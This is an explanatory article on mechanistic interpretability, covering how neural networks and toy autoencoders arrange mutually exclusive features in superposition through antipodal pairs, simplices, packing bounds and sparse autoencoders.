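# How neural networks arrange features that rarely or never occur together

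## Features, directions and what it means for two features to exclude each other

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers called activations, and computes its output from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent. They usually describe a list of activations as a mixture of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this word names a month". Each feature has a value that is zero when the property is absent. A language model seems to represent far more properties than it has numbers to store them in, so some features have to share space. Features that rarely or never occur together are the natural candidates for sharing, since they would seldom interfere with each other.

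### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual starting point. It treats the activations as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. Each feature has a fixed direction in that space, and the network adds this direction to the vector in proportion to the feature's value. If "French" has the value 0.8 and "names a month" has the value 0.3, the vector is 0.8 times the French direction plus 0.3 times the month direction. Word vectors gave an early and famous hint that networks work this way, because "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

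It is still unclear how far this picture holds. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, separates a strong version, in which every concept has its own direction, from a weak one, in which only some do. The weak version has good support, because simple linear probes can read many concepts off the activations of many models. There are known counterexamples to the strong version, including concepts that spread over several dimensions.

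The simplest way to read a feature back out is to take the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. For two vectors of length 1, the dot product equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of other lengths, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. When all the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the dot product gives each feature's value exactly.

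A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that stores more than m features has them in superposition, and some of their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a bit of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, an error known as interference. For features to count as being in superposition, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) also requires that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. This condition is sensible because without it any set of overlapping directions would count as superposition.

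*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with three feature directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which are exactly the original feature values.

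Suppose instead that features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1. Their directions add up to a vector pointing exactly away from direction 3, and its dot products with the three directions are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both active features come out at half their true value. A better decoder could still recover the correct values. But if all three features are active with equal values, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

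The same three directions can represent three features perfectly or badly, depending on which features occur together. If no two of the features ever occur together, two dimensions are enough to represent all three without error.

A plane has only two dimensions, but real activation spaces usually have many more. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. So besides pointing features away from each other, a large network can give them all slightly overlapping directions and tolerate a little interference between them.

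### The toy autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues studied how features share space by building a toy autoencoder and choosing its features themselves. Most later work on the subject uses this autoencoder or a variant of it.

Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the n values into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the same matrix, transposed, expands them again:

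h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, x′ is the reconstruction, and b is a list of n adjustable offsets, or biases. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between x and x′. Each feature's error can be multiplied by an importance weight, though many experiments weight all features equally.

Substituting the first line into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The arrangement of the features therefore enters the output only through WᵀW, an n-by-n table in which the entry for features i and j is the dot product of their directions. Prieto and colleagues write out the reconstruction of a single feature in this form:

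x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the direction, and the sum is the interference. For the three directions in the plane, the table has 1 along the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. When feature i is absent, the ReLU removes negative interference, but positive interference produces a false reading unless a negative bias cancels it. That bias also reduces the true signal when the feature is present.

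Elhage and colleagues also define a measure of how much room one feature gets, its feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In an antipodal pair, where two features of equal length point in exactly opposite directions along one line, each scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, each scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three scores add up to 2, the number of dimensions in a plane. Shi and colleagues note that the total can never exceed m, which is why it is fair to think of the score as a share of a fixed budget. An antipodal pair is the tighter of these two packings, at two features per dimension against one and a half, and it is the arrangement that small models trained on exclusive features tend to reach.

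The formula squares the dot products, which removes their sign. Two features pointing in the same direction therefore also score 1/2 each, although a readout could not distinguish them. To find antipodal pairs, one has to look at the cosine similarities.

### Independent, anti-correlated and exclusive features

If two features are independent and each is active on a fraction p of inputs, both are active on a fraction p². If they are anti-correlated, they occur together less often than that. If they are mutually exclusive, they never occur together. "The current word is Monday" and "the current word is Tuesday" are logically exclusive. Marine biology and abstract algebra are only anti-correlated, since a page could discuss both.

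Terminology varies between papers. Elhage and colleagues use the term "anticorrelated feature sets" for sets in which only one feature can be active at a time. In stricter terminology, these features are mutually exclusive.

It would be natural to look for exclusive features by looking for strongly negative correlations. For sparse features this does not work. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables, known as the phi coefficient, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the probability that both are active minus p². For exclusive features that leaves −p². With equal frequencies, the product of the standard deviations is p(1 − p), so

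φ = −p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

This is also the lowest correlation possible between two features that are each active with frequency p, when p is at most 1/2 (*Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*, 2017). It reaches −1 only at p = 1/2. For features that are active 1% of the time, perfect exclusion gives a correlation of −0.0101, which is easy to mistake for zero in a list of correlations.

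| Frequency p of each feature | φ if the two are exclusive | Expected joint occurrences in a million tokens if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | −0.111 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.0101 | 100 |
| 0.001 | −0.0010 | 1 |

(A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, a word or a piece of one.)

Counting joint occurrences works better than computing correlations. If two independent features each occur with probability p = 0.01 per token, they should occur together about 100 times in a million tokens, so a count of zero is strong evidence that they exclude each other. But counting also becomes unreliable for rarer features. At p = 0.001, the expected count is 1, and more than a third of million-token samples would contain no joint occurrence even if the features were independent. Distinguishing exclusion from rarity then requires much more text.

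### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of sign

In a real language model both the features and their directions are unknown, and researchers have to estimate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, called latents, almost all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as a weighted sum:

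z = σ(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = Dz + b_dec

Each column of D is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The function σ decides which latents fire. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature of the model, and its decoder direction to that feature's direction. This is not guaranteed, since SAEs trained on the same data can end up with substantially different sets of latents if they start from different random weights.

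Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 32,768 latents on two language models whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. In a space that size, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. A pair of decoder directions with a cosine similarity near −1 therefore needs an explanation other than chance.

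Early SAEs used a ReLU for σ and added a penalty on the sum of the latents to keep most of them at zero. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be large. Barez and colleagues describe the main replacements. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero, leaving the rest unchanged. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32 and 150. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Among public SAE collections, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and Llama Scope uses TopK.

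In all these designs, a latent never goes below zero. This was a choice, since classical sparse coding, the older method from which SAEs descend, allowed negative coefficients. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK rules from sparse coding, and each derivation includes an explicit ban on negative values.

Because an SAE's latents cannot take negative values, it needs two of them to represent a signed axis, which is a single quantity that a model stores as positive or negative multiples of one direction d. In an example from Wieciech and colleagues, the quantity is positive when a text describes pressure as too high and negative when it describes pressure as too low. A latent with decoder direction d can reconstruct only the positive half, so the SAE needs a second latent, with decoder direction −d, for the negative half.

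The two latents have no reason to fire together. If they fired with strengths 5 and 3, the result would be 5d − 3d = 2d, which the first latent could produce alone with strength 2. Using only the first latent reduces a penalty on the sum of the strengths, and under TopK it frees one of the k places. A single latent could replace both if the decoder's bias moved the zero point to the far end of the axis, but that latent would then have to fire on nearly every input, which the training discourages.

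One signed axis turns into two latents that point in opposite directions and rarely fire together. Two unrelated, mutually exclusive features in an antipodal pair would look the same. We can't tell whether the model contains one signed axis or two separate features from the decoder directions and the firing record alone.

### Sharing to save space and sharing because of meaning

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. In incidental interference, the features are unrelated and share dimensions only to save space. A network can use the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra, for example, because they almost never come up together. An interpretability researcher would want to undo this kind of sharing. In structural interference, the arrangement of the features carries information. The days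 of the week may share a subspace because the network needs their order and their cycle, and separating the features would destroy that information.

Ivanov and colleagues give an illustration with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. They present both arrangements as structural because the members of each group belong together. But the triangle is the same as in the example of three features in a plane, and heads and tails are an antipodal pair like any other. Replacing the hand shapes with three unrelated topics would leave the table WᵀW unchanged. Exclusion doesn't distinguish the two kinds of sharing either, since a coin never lands on both sides and heads and tails therefore exclude each other as strictly as two features can. Telling the two kinds apart requires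 information beyond the angles, such as what the features mean or what happens to the model's output when somebody changes them.

There are good reasons not to apply the toy picture directly to language models. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and that large models use superposition at all is still a hypothesis. Prieto and colleagues add that most toy experiments use sparse, independent features, unlike real ones. In language models, researchers have found the months of the year arranged in a circle and related features clustered together. We would expect neither arrangement if the only aim were to keep interference low.

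In small models, mutually exclusive features end up pointing in opposite directions. Does this also happen in real networks? And when two directions in a language model are opposite, do they represent two separate features that training arranged this way because they never occur together, or the positive and negative values of a single variable?

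## What theory says sharing a dimension costs

The toy autoencoder is simple enough that we can calculate by hand the loss from an antipodal pair. The same calculation gives the gain from pairing mutually exclusive features, which is very small when the features are rare.

### The cost of one pair

A network can store two features, with values x₁ and x₂, in one dimension by giving feature 1 the direction +1 and feature 2 the direction −1. The activation is then h = x₁ − x₂. With the biases at zero, the two readouts are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

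If only feature 1 is active, with value v, then h = v. The first readout gives v and the second gives ReLU(−v) = 0, and both are correct. If only feature 2 is active, h is negative, so the first readout gives 0 and the second gives feature 2's value. The readouts make no error as long as at most one of the two features is active.

Now suppose both are active, with values v₁ and v₂, and v₁ is the larger. The readouts give v₁ − v₂ and 0. The first is too low by v₂, and so is the second. The total squared error is therefore

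2 · min(v₁, v₂)²

When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the smaller one has density 2(1 − t), and its average square is ∫ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 1/6. A joint occurrence therefore adds twice that, or 1/3, to the loss on average. If the two features occur together on a fraction q of inputs, the pair adds an average of q/3 per input. q is p² for independent features that each occur with frequency p, and zero for exclusive features.

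All of this depends on the ReLU. Without it, the readouts would be x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and each would be wrong by the whole value of the other feature whenever that feature was active, even if the two never occurred together. Even with the best biases, the pair's total loss would be exactly twice the loss from leaving one feature out. Elhage and colleagues make the more general point that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

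What does it cost to leave a feature out? The best the network can do then is to output the feature's average value every time, and the error is the feature's variance. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, give this cost for any distribution of values. For values uniform between 0 and 1 it comes to

p/3 − p²/4

The table compares the options for two equally important features that have to make do with one dimension.

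| Frequency p of each feature | Drop one feature | Pair them, if independent | Pair them, if exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16,042 | 833 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3,308 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 333 | 0.33 | 0 |

(Total squared error over a million inputs.)

At p = 0.05, pairing two independent features avoids 95% of the loss from dropping one, and at p = 0.01 it avoids 99%. Independent features are worth pairing at any frequency below 4/7, so features don't have to be mutually exclusive to share a dimension.

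The formula q/3 also covers features that always occur together. In that case q equals p, so placing the pair in opposite directions gives a loss of p/3, which is higher than the loss from dropping one of them. Positively correlated features are therefore bad candidates for opposite directions.

### How much exclusion adds

If each feature is active with probability p, pairing a feature with one that never occurs alongside it, instead of one that occurs independently, lowers the loss by p²/3. When features become ten times rarer, this gain becomes a hundred times smaller, while the benefit of representing a feature at all becomes only ten times smaller. At p = 0.001, the gain is about a thousandth of that benefit.

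The training data also does very little to push the network toward the better partner, because the two arrangements differ only on inputs where the independent partners are both active. That happens on one input in 400 at p = 0.05, one in 10,000 at p = 0.01, and one in a million at p = 0.001. A long training run might still produce the exclusive pairing, but other influences on the geometry could easily outweigh so weak a signal.

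Elhage and colleagues split the loss in a way that shows why this happens. They group inputs by the number of active features. Inputs with no active feature only penalize positive biases. For inputs with exactly one active feature i, at full strength, and with all features equally important, the loss is

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum rewards the network for representing features, and the second penalizes false readings. Negative dot products add nothing to the second sum, so the expression favors directions that point away from each other. It contains no information about which features occur together, and which features end up opposite each other makes no difference to it. Co-occurrence first matters for inputs with two active features, which are a small minority in a small, very sparse model.

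In a large network, by contrast, many features are active on any given input, even if each one is rare. The calculation for a pair still holds if all other features are at right angles to the pair's dimension, because they then cannot interfere with it. If the pair also overlaps with other features, the two features occurring together is only one of many sources of error.

The quadratic growth also appears beyond pairs. Guo and colleagues studied toy autoencoders with 10,000 independent features, whose directions they model as roughly random. The loss grows approximately with the square of the number of active features in wide models, which represent every feature, and in proportion to that number in narrow models, which leave most features out. The width at which a model begins to represent every feature grows roughly as a · log(n/a), where a is the average number of active features and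 n is the total. So when features are rare, giving a feature a direction at all reduces the loss much more than choosing which features are its neighbors.

If two independent features occur with different frequencies p₁ and p₂, sharing a dimension adds p₁p₂/3 to the loss. If feature 2 is rare, dropping it would add about p₂/3, so interference cancels a fraction p₁ of the benefit of representing it. When feature 1 is active on half of all inputs, that is about half the benefit, however rare feature 2 is. There would be no interference if feature 1 were just as frequent but never occurred with feature 2.

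This suggests that two mutually exclusive features should have a strong tendency to take opposite directions when at least one of them is frequent, and almost none when both are rare. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) anticipates something like this when it suggests that even a prevalent, important feature probably has rare features that are anti-correlated with it and could share its space.

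Unequal importance also makes sharing a dimension less worthwhile. Let errors on feature 1 have weight 1 and errors on feature 2 have weight I, where I is at most 1. If the features are independent, pairing them beats dropping feature 2 only when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). When feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, the limit is p = 0.16. Above that frequency, the added error on feature 1 outweighs the gain from representing feature 2. If the features never occur together, there is no limit, because pairing them adds no error to feature 1.

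### Simultaneous and alternating interference

Gurnee and colleagues have names for the two situations in the pair calculation. Simultaneous interference arises when features A and B are both active and the network has to detect both. Alternating interference arises when only one is active and the network has to distinguish it from the other.

For independent features, the probability of alternating interference and the benefit of representing a feature are both roughly proportional to p. The probability of simultaneous interference scales with p². Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share space, and that it stops being a problem when features are sufficiently rare and uncorrelated.

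Features that never occur together cause no simultaneous interference, but they can still cause alternating interference. In an antipodal pair, the ReLU already removes alternating interference, so none of either kind remains. In tighter arrangements, where some dot products are positive, alternating interference returns even if the features never occur together, and the network again needs a negative bias.

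Gurnee and colleagues' main example of exclusive features is n-grams, short sequences of tokens such as "social security" or "prime factors". For a fixed length n, exactly one of an enormous number of possible n-grams can end at the current token. An n-gram is also a binary feature, either present or absent. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 two-word compounds in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many neurons in the early layers distinguished a compound almost perfectly from its two words appearing apart. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated n-grams. The summed activations of three such neurons distinguished "social security" nearly perfectly from all other token combinations the researchers observed.

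This is good evidence that mutually exclusive features share neurons in language models, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are exclusive. N-grams are also rare, binary and easy to detect with a sharp threshold, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, and each of these properties makes sharing less harmful. Each compound activates several neurons, and the network distinguishes compounds by which combination is active rather than by opposite directions.

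### How many exclusive features fit

Suppose at most one feature in a set is ever active, its value can be anything between 0 and 1, and the toy autoencoder must recover this value exactly. How many features can the autoencoder store in m dimensions?

When feature i is active with value v, its readout is ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²v + bᵢ). This equals v for every v only if the direction wᵢ has length 1 and the bias bᵢ is zero. Every other readout j must stay at zero. Because the biases are zero, this requires wⱼ · wᵢ ≤ 0, so no two directions may form an acute angle.

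Robert Rankin proved in 1955 that at most 2m directions can satisfy this condition. Naszódi and Polyanskii (2019), in *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory*, give a short proof:

1. Let G be the table of dot products of n vectors of length 1, and let H = I − G, where I is the identity matrix. If no two vectors form an acute angle, H has no negative entries.
2. G has rank at most m, so at least n − m of its eigenvalues are zero. The corresponding eigenvalues of H are 1. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, 1 is also the largest eigenvalue of H.
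3. A theorem by Frobenius states that in a matrix without negative entries, the largest eigenvalue is also the largest in absolute value. So no eigenvalue of H lies below −1.
4. The diagonal of H contains only zeros, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. At most m eigenvalues are left to cancel n − m ones, and each can contribute at most −1. Hence n − m ≤ m, or n ≤ 2m.

The only arrangement that reaches the limit, apart from rotations and reflections, is m mutually perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors, as *Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (2020) explains. In three dimensions, these vectors point to the six corners of an octahedron. If a network has twice as many exclusive features as dimensions and must recover them exactly, it can only use this arrangement.

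With fewer features, one alternative is the simplex, in which all directions are equally far apart, such as an opposite pair on a line, a triangle in a plane, or a tetrahedron in three dimensions. *Low frame coherence via zero-mean tensor embeddings* (2017) states Rankin's results in terms of dot products. The largest dot product between any two of n directions in m dimensions is at least −1/(n − 1), and it cannot be negative once n exceeds m + 1. In a simplex, every pair of directions has a dot product of exactly −1/(n − 1).

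However, a simplex of k features needs k − 1 dimensions, while antipodal pairs need only k/2. Twelve exclusive features take up eleven dimensions as a simplex and six as pairs. Every simplex holds one more feature than it has dimensions, so dividing the space into pairs, the smallest simplices, gains that extra feature as often as possible. Both arrangements recover exclusive features without error, but pairs are preferable because they leave more dimensions free for other uses.

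Networks can make features share dimensions even when unused dimensions are available. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, found this in networks they trained to classify graphs, where some runs settled into fewer dimensions than there were features to represent. They explain this partly by the loss, which was lower when the directions of different classes were at obtuse angles. Turning one direction slightly into an unused dimension brings its angles closer to 90 degrees, which at first increases the loss. Another cause they found is that a ReLU can switch a channel off for the entire dataset.

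### Binary features on a circle

The limit of 2m applies to features with graded values. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a negative bias can remove positive interference without losing information, so two dimensions can hold any number of mutually exclusive features.

Gurnee and colleagues give the construction. Place k directions at equal distances around a circle of radius α. When one feature is active, its own dot product is α², and that of its nearest neighbors is α² cos(2π/k). A bias of −α² cos(2π/k) brings the neighbors down to exactly zero. For the active feature to come out as 1, the squared length of the directions must be

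α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/k))

| Features k on the circle | Squared length α² | Bias | Values that read as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 1.4 | −0.4 | up to 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.4 | −2.4 | up to 0.71 |
| 12 | 7.5 | −6.5 | up to 0.87 |

Four features, Rankin's limit for a plane, form two antipodal pairs at right angles and need no bias. With five or more, the readout outputs zero for weak values, and with eight it outputs zero even for a feature at half strength. The squared length of each feature's weight vector grows roughly as k²/20, where k is the number of features, so a hundred features would need a squared length of about 507. Longer weights also amplify any noise in the activations.

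The circle can also produce much larger errors than a pair when features occur together. If features 1 and 3 of the eight are both active, their directions add up to a vector pointing at feature 2, so the network outputs 2.4 for feature 2 although it is absent. The squared error is 5.8, while the worst possible error in an antipodal pair is 2. The circle therefore suits features that logically cannot occur together, such as n-grams, much better than topics that merely tend not to.

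Gurnee and colleagues treated large weights combined with large negative biases as a possible sign of this kind of packing. They found this pattern mainly in the early layers of the Pythia models, where they had also found the n-gram neurons. The construction strictly applies only to the toy autoencoder, not to those layers, and they acknowledge that something else might produce the pattern.

### From exact to approximate recovery

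Sparse autoencoders usually have far more latents than the limit allows. One of the sizes in the Gemma Scope collection has 16,384 latents for activations with 2,304 dimensions, while exact recovery would allow at most 4,608. If every latent stands for a feature of the model, there are too many features to arrange in opposite pairs at right angles to each other, so some pairs of directions must form acute angles.

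The Welch bound, which Guo and colleagues use, also helps estimate how much of the overlap an opposite partner could account for. Under this bound, the squared dot products among n directions of length 1 in m dimensions average at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), so each feature's squared dot products with all the others add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. When n = 2m, this minimum is 1, and a single opposite partner supplies all of it. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the minimum is about 6.1. An exactly opposite partner would still contribute only 1, so a latent that had one would, on average, have more than five times as much squared overlap with the rest of the dictionary.

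A network can still store this many features if small errors are acceptable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most a features are active at once, about a² · log n dimensions are enough to read all n features approximately with dot products. Random directions are sufficient, since the dot products between them only have to be small enough that a of them together stay below the tolerated error. The paper also shows that adding a bias and an activation function does not substantially reduce the number of dimensions needed. In such an arrangement, nearly all angles between features are close to 90 degrees, and no feature needs another one pointing in the opposite direction.

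Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector that stores a feature from the vector that reads it, which weakens the link between exclusion and opposite directions. The toy autoencoder uses the same vector for both, but later layers of a language model can read a feature with a different one. Accurate reading requires each reading vector to be nearly at right angles to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions themselves can all be almost the same. The reading vectors have to line up with the feature vectors only if all of them have lengths close to 1.

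A variation on the circle shows what this freedom allows. Feature i has the direction (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1) and the reading vector α² · (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, −cos(2π/k)), where the angles θᵢ are spread evenly around the circle and α² is the same as before. When feature i is active with value v, its own reading is exactly v, its neighbors read zero, and all other readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. The third coordinate replaces the bias, but it scales with v, so weak values survive. Three dimensions can therefore hold any number of graded, mutually exclusive features without error, but the long reading vectors make the readout sensitive to noise.

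In this arrangement, no two features point in opposite directions. With eight features, the cosine similarities range from 0.85 between neighbors to 0 across the circle. Rankin's limit and the preference for antipodal pairs both depend on the assumption that the network stores and reads a feature with the same vector. So finding that mutually exclusive features in a language model don't point in opposite directions would not show that the model fails to take advantage of their exclusion.

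### Exclusive classes under a softmax

The autoencoder reads each feature separately. Classifiers usually read a set of exclusive classes together, using a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Language models do the same when they predict the next token. The softmax output depends only on the differences between the scores, and this changes which arrangement is best.

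Suppose four classes have directions of length 1, and the activation vector equals the direction of the correct class. If the directions form two perpendicular antipodal pairs in a plane, the correct class scores 1, its opposite scores −1, and the other two score 0. The correct class then scores 2 more than its opposite but only 1 more than the others. If the directions form a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions, the correct class scores 4/3 more than each of the others. With a sharp softmax, the highest-scoring incorrect classes account for most of the loss, so the tetrahedron is better.

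Trained classifiers arrive at this arrangement. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) followed image classifiers through long training runs and described a pattern they named neural collapse. The activations for all images of a class converge to a single point, the class mean. Once the overall average is subtracted, the C class means form a simplex, in which every pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(C − 1). The output weights for the classes converge to the same simplex, up to scale.

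With two classes, the directions are exactly opposite. With ten, their cosine similarity is −0.11, and with a hundred it is −0.0101, which is nearly a right angle. If the classes are equally frequent, these values equal the correlation between mutually exclusive features, −p/(1 − p), because each of the C classes then has frequency p = 1/C. With many classes, the directions are barely opposed even though the classes never occur together, because each direction has to be separated from all the others at once.

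A simplex requires at least C − 1 dimensions, and language models have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied this case with all activations and class directions fixed at length 1. For a sufficiently sharp softmax, they predict an arrangement they call a softmax code, in which each class direction is as far as possible from the convex hull of the others (the set of all their weighted averages). When there are enough dimensions for a simplex, the softmax code is a simplex. To test the prediction, they trained an image classifier on 100 classes with only ten dimensions in its last layer, and the class directions approached the predicted arrangement.

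In a softmax code, unlike in a simplex, some classes are closer together than others, so it matters which class gets which direction. Jiang and colleagues found that similar classes, such as cat and dog, tend to get closer directions than dissimilar ones, such as cat and truck. Forcing a different assignment on the network made it perform worse. The labels cat and dog never occur together, and neither do cat and truck, so the difference in distance comes from similarity rather than exclusion.

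## Small trained models with exclusive features built in

The calculations above identify the arrangement with the lowest loss, but training may not find it. To see which arrangements training finds, Elhage and colleagues trained toy autoencoders on data in which they controlled which features occurred together.

The models were trained on two kinds of feature sets. In an exclusive set, all members are zero with probability S. Otherwise, exactly one randomly chosen member is active, with a value between 0 and 1. In a correlated set, one random draw makes the members either all zero or all active, and the active members take independent values. In an image classifier, fur, ears and eyes might form a correlated set, because they tend to appear together in pictures of animals. Most of these models have two dimensions, so a plot can show every feature direction.

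### Four features in a plane

The basic experiment had two sets of two features in two dimensions. When the features in each set were exclusive, they ended up in opposite directions. When they were correlated, they ended up at right angles, which left the direction opposite each one free for a feature from the other set.

In both cases, the features form two opposite pairs at right angles. By Rankin's limit, no other arrangement of four features in a plane lets the readout recover them without error when they occur one at a time. But four features can be divided into two opposite pairs in three ways, and one way is better than another only for inputs with several active features.

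The pair formula from the previous section gives the size of the difference. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs.

| Type of set | Members opposite each other | Members at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 0 | 1,667 |
| Correlated | 33,333 | 1,667 |

(Total squared error over a million inputs, with all biases at zero.)

Choosing the wrong division increases the loss 19 times as much for correlated features as for exclusive ones. Training therefore favors keeping correlated features apart much more strongly than it favors putting exclusive features opposite each other, and this difference grows as features become rarer.

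The result for exclusive features is less likely to be a coincidence than the result for correlated features. A random division would put exclusive partners opposite each other one time in three, but correlated partners at right angles two times in three.

The evidence for both results is a handful of plotted models, which don't show how often training fails. Training did fail in a related experiment with five features in two dimensions, where gradient descent, the standard training procedure, had trouble moving from one shape to another and often stopped at a solution that was not the best. Elhage and colleagues got clean results there by training each model several times and keeping the one with the lowest loss. This is a good way to find the best arrangement, but a language model is usually trained only once.

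### When correlated features run out of room

Three correlated pairs cannot all have their members at right angles in a plane without the pairs interfering with one another, so the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair next to each other. Six independent features do not form a hexagon.

Neighboring features in a hexagon have a positive dot product, which normally leads to false readings. But correlated partners in these experiments are always active together, so neither is ever falsely read as active. The overlap only distorts their values. Placing them in opposite directions would cause much more error, as in the table above.

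As Elhage and colleagues made the features denser, the pairs began to merge. When features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, all six kept separate directions. Between roughly 5% and 15%, one pair merged into a single direction, and between 15% and 20% a second pair did. From about 25%, all three had merged. The merged direction represents the sum of the two features, and the model discards their difference. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, does the same.

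A model that merges two features that always occur together, storing only their sum, can lose little of their variance. If the features are rare and their values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 when they occur, the sum direction has almost seven times as much variance as the difference direction. Storing only the sum therefore keeps about seven eighths of the variance and uses one dimension instead of two.

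A larger model had enough dimensions to avoid merging features. Elhage and colleagues trained it on two correlated sets of ten features, with ten dimensions for all twenty. Within each set, the ten directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so each set formed what they call a local almost-orthogonal basis. Nearly all the overlap was between the two sets, so although the model as a whole was in superposition, there was hardly any interference when an input activated only one set.

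In their summary, models represent correlated features in directions at right angles if possible, in neighboring directions if not, and in a single merged direction if there isn't room even for that. When exclusive features have to share space, they tend to share it with each other, with negative dot products and ideally in opposite directions.

### Larger exclusive groups

A set of two exclusive features is a special case because it fits perfectly into one dimension. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained the same autoencoder on two groups of 20 mutually exclusive features, with 12 dimensions in total. Within each group, 25% of inputs had no active feature and the other 75% had exactly one.

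The two groups ended up in five-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other, so features overlapped only with others in their own group. By Rankin's limit, five dimensions can hold only ten exclusive features without error, so with 20 features some directions had to form acute angles. The reconstruction missed 5.9% of the variance. The network left two of its twelve dimensions unused even though its features overlapped. Pertl and colleagues found the same pattern in graph networks.

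The frequencies explain why the groups separated so cleanly. Each feature was active on only 3.75% of inputs, so two given features from different groups were rarely active together. But both groups had an active feature on 56% of inputs, and if the groups had shared dimensions, some pair of features would have interfered on each of those inputs.

In this experiment, exclusion determined which features shared a subspace, but the features could not all be opposite each other. Searching only for opposite directions would miss most of this structure.

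Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. They say sparsity helps because it makes features nearly exclusive. This fits the calculation in which an antipodal pair produces errors only when both features are active. However, their experiment can't separate the two conditions, because a large exclusive group is always sparse. In an exclusive group of 20 features, the average feature can be active on at most 5% of inputs.

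### Pairs between independent features

Antipodal pairs also form without any exclusion built into the data. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 independent, equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active. They estimated how many features each model represented by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions. A direction's length is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it drops it. Dividing the number of dimensions by this total gives the average number of dimensions per represented feature.

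The average number of dimensions per feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, rather than falling smoothly as features became rarer. At 1/2, thirty dimensions hold about sixty features. The feature directions formed antipodal pairs.

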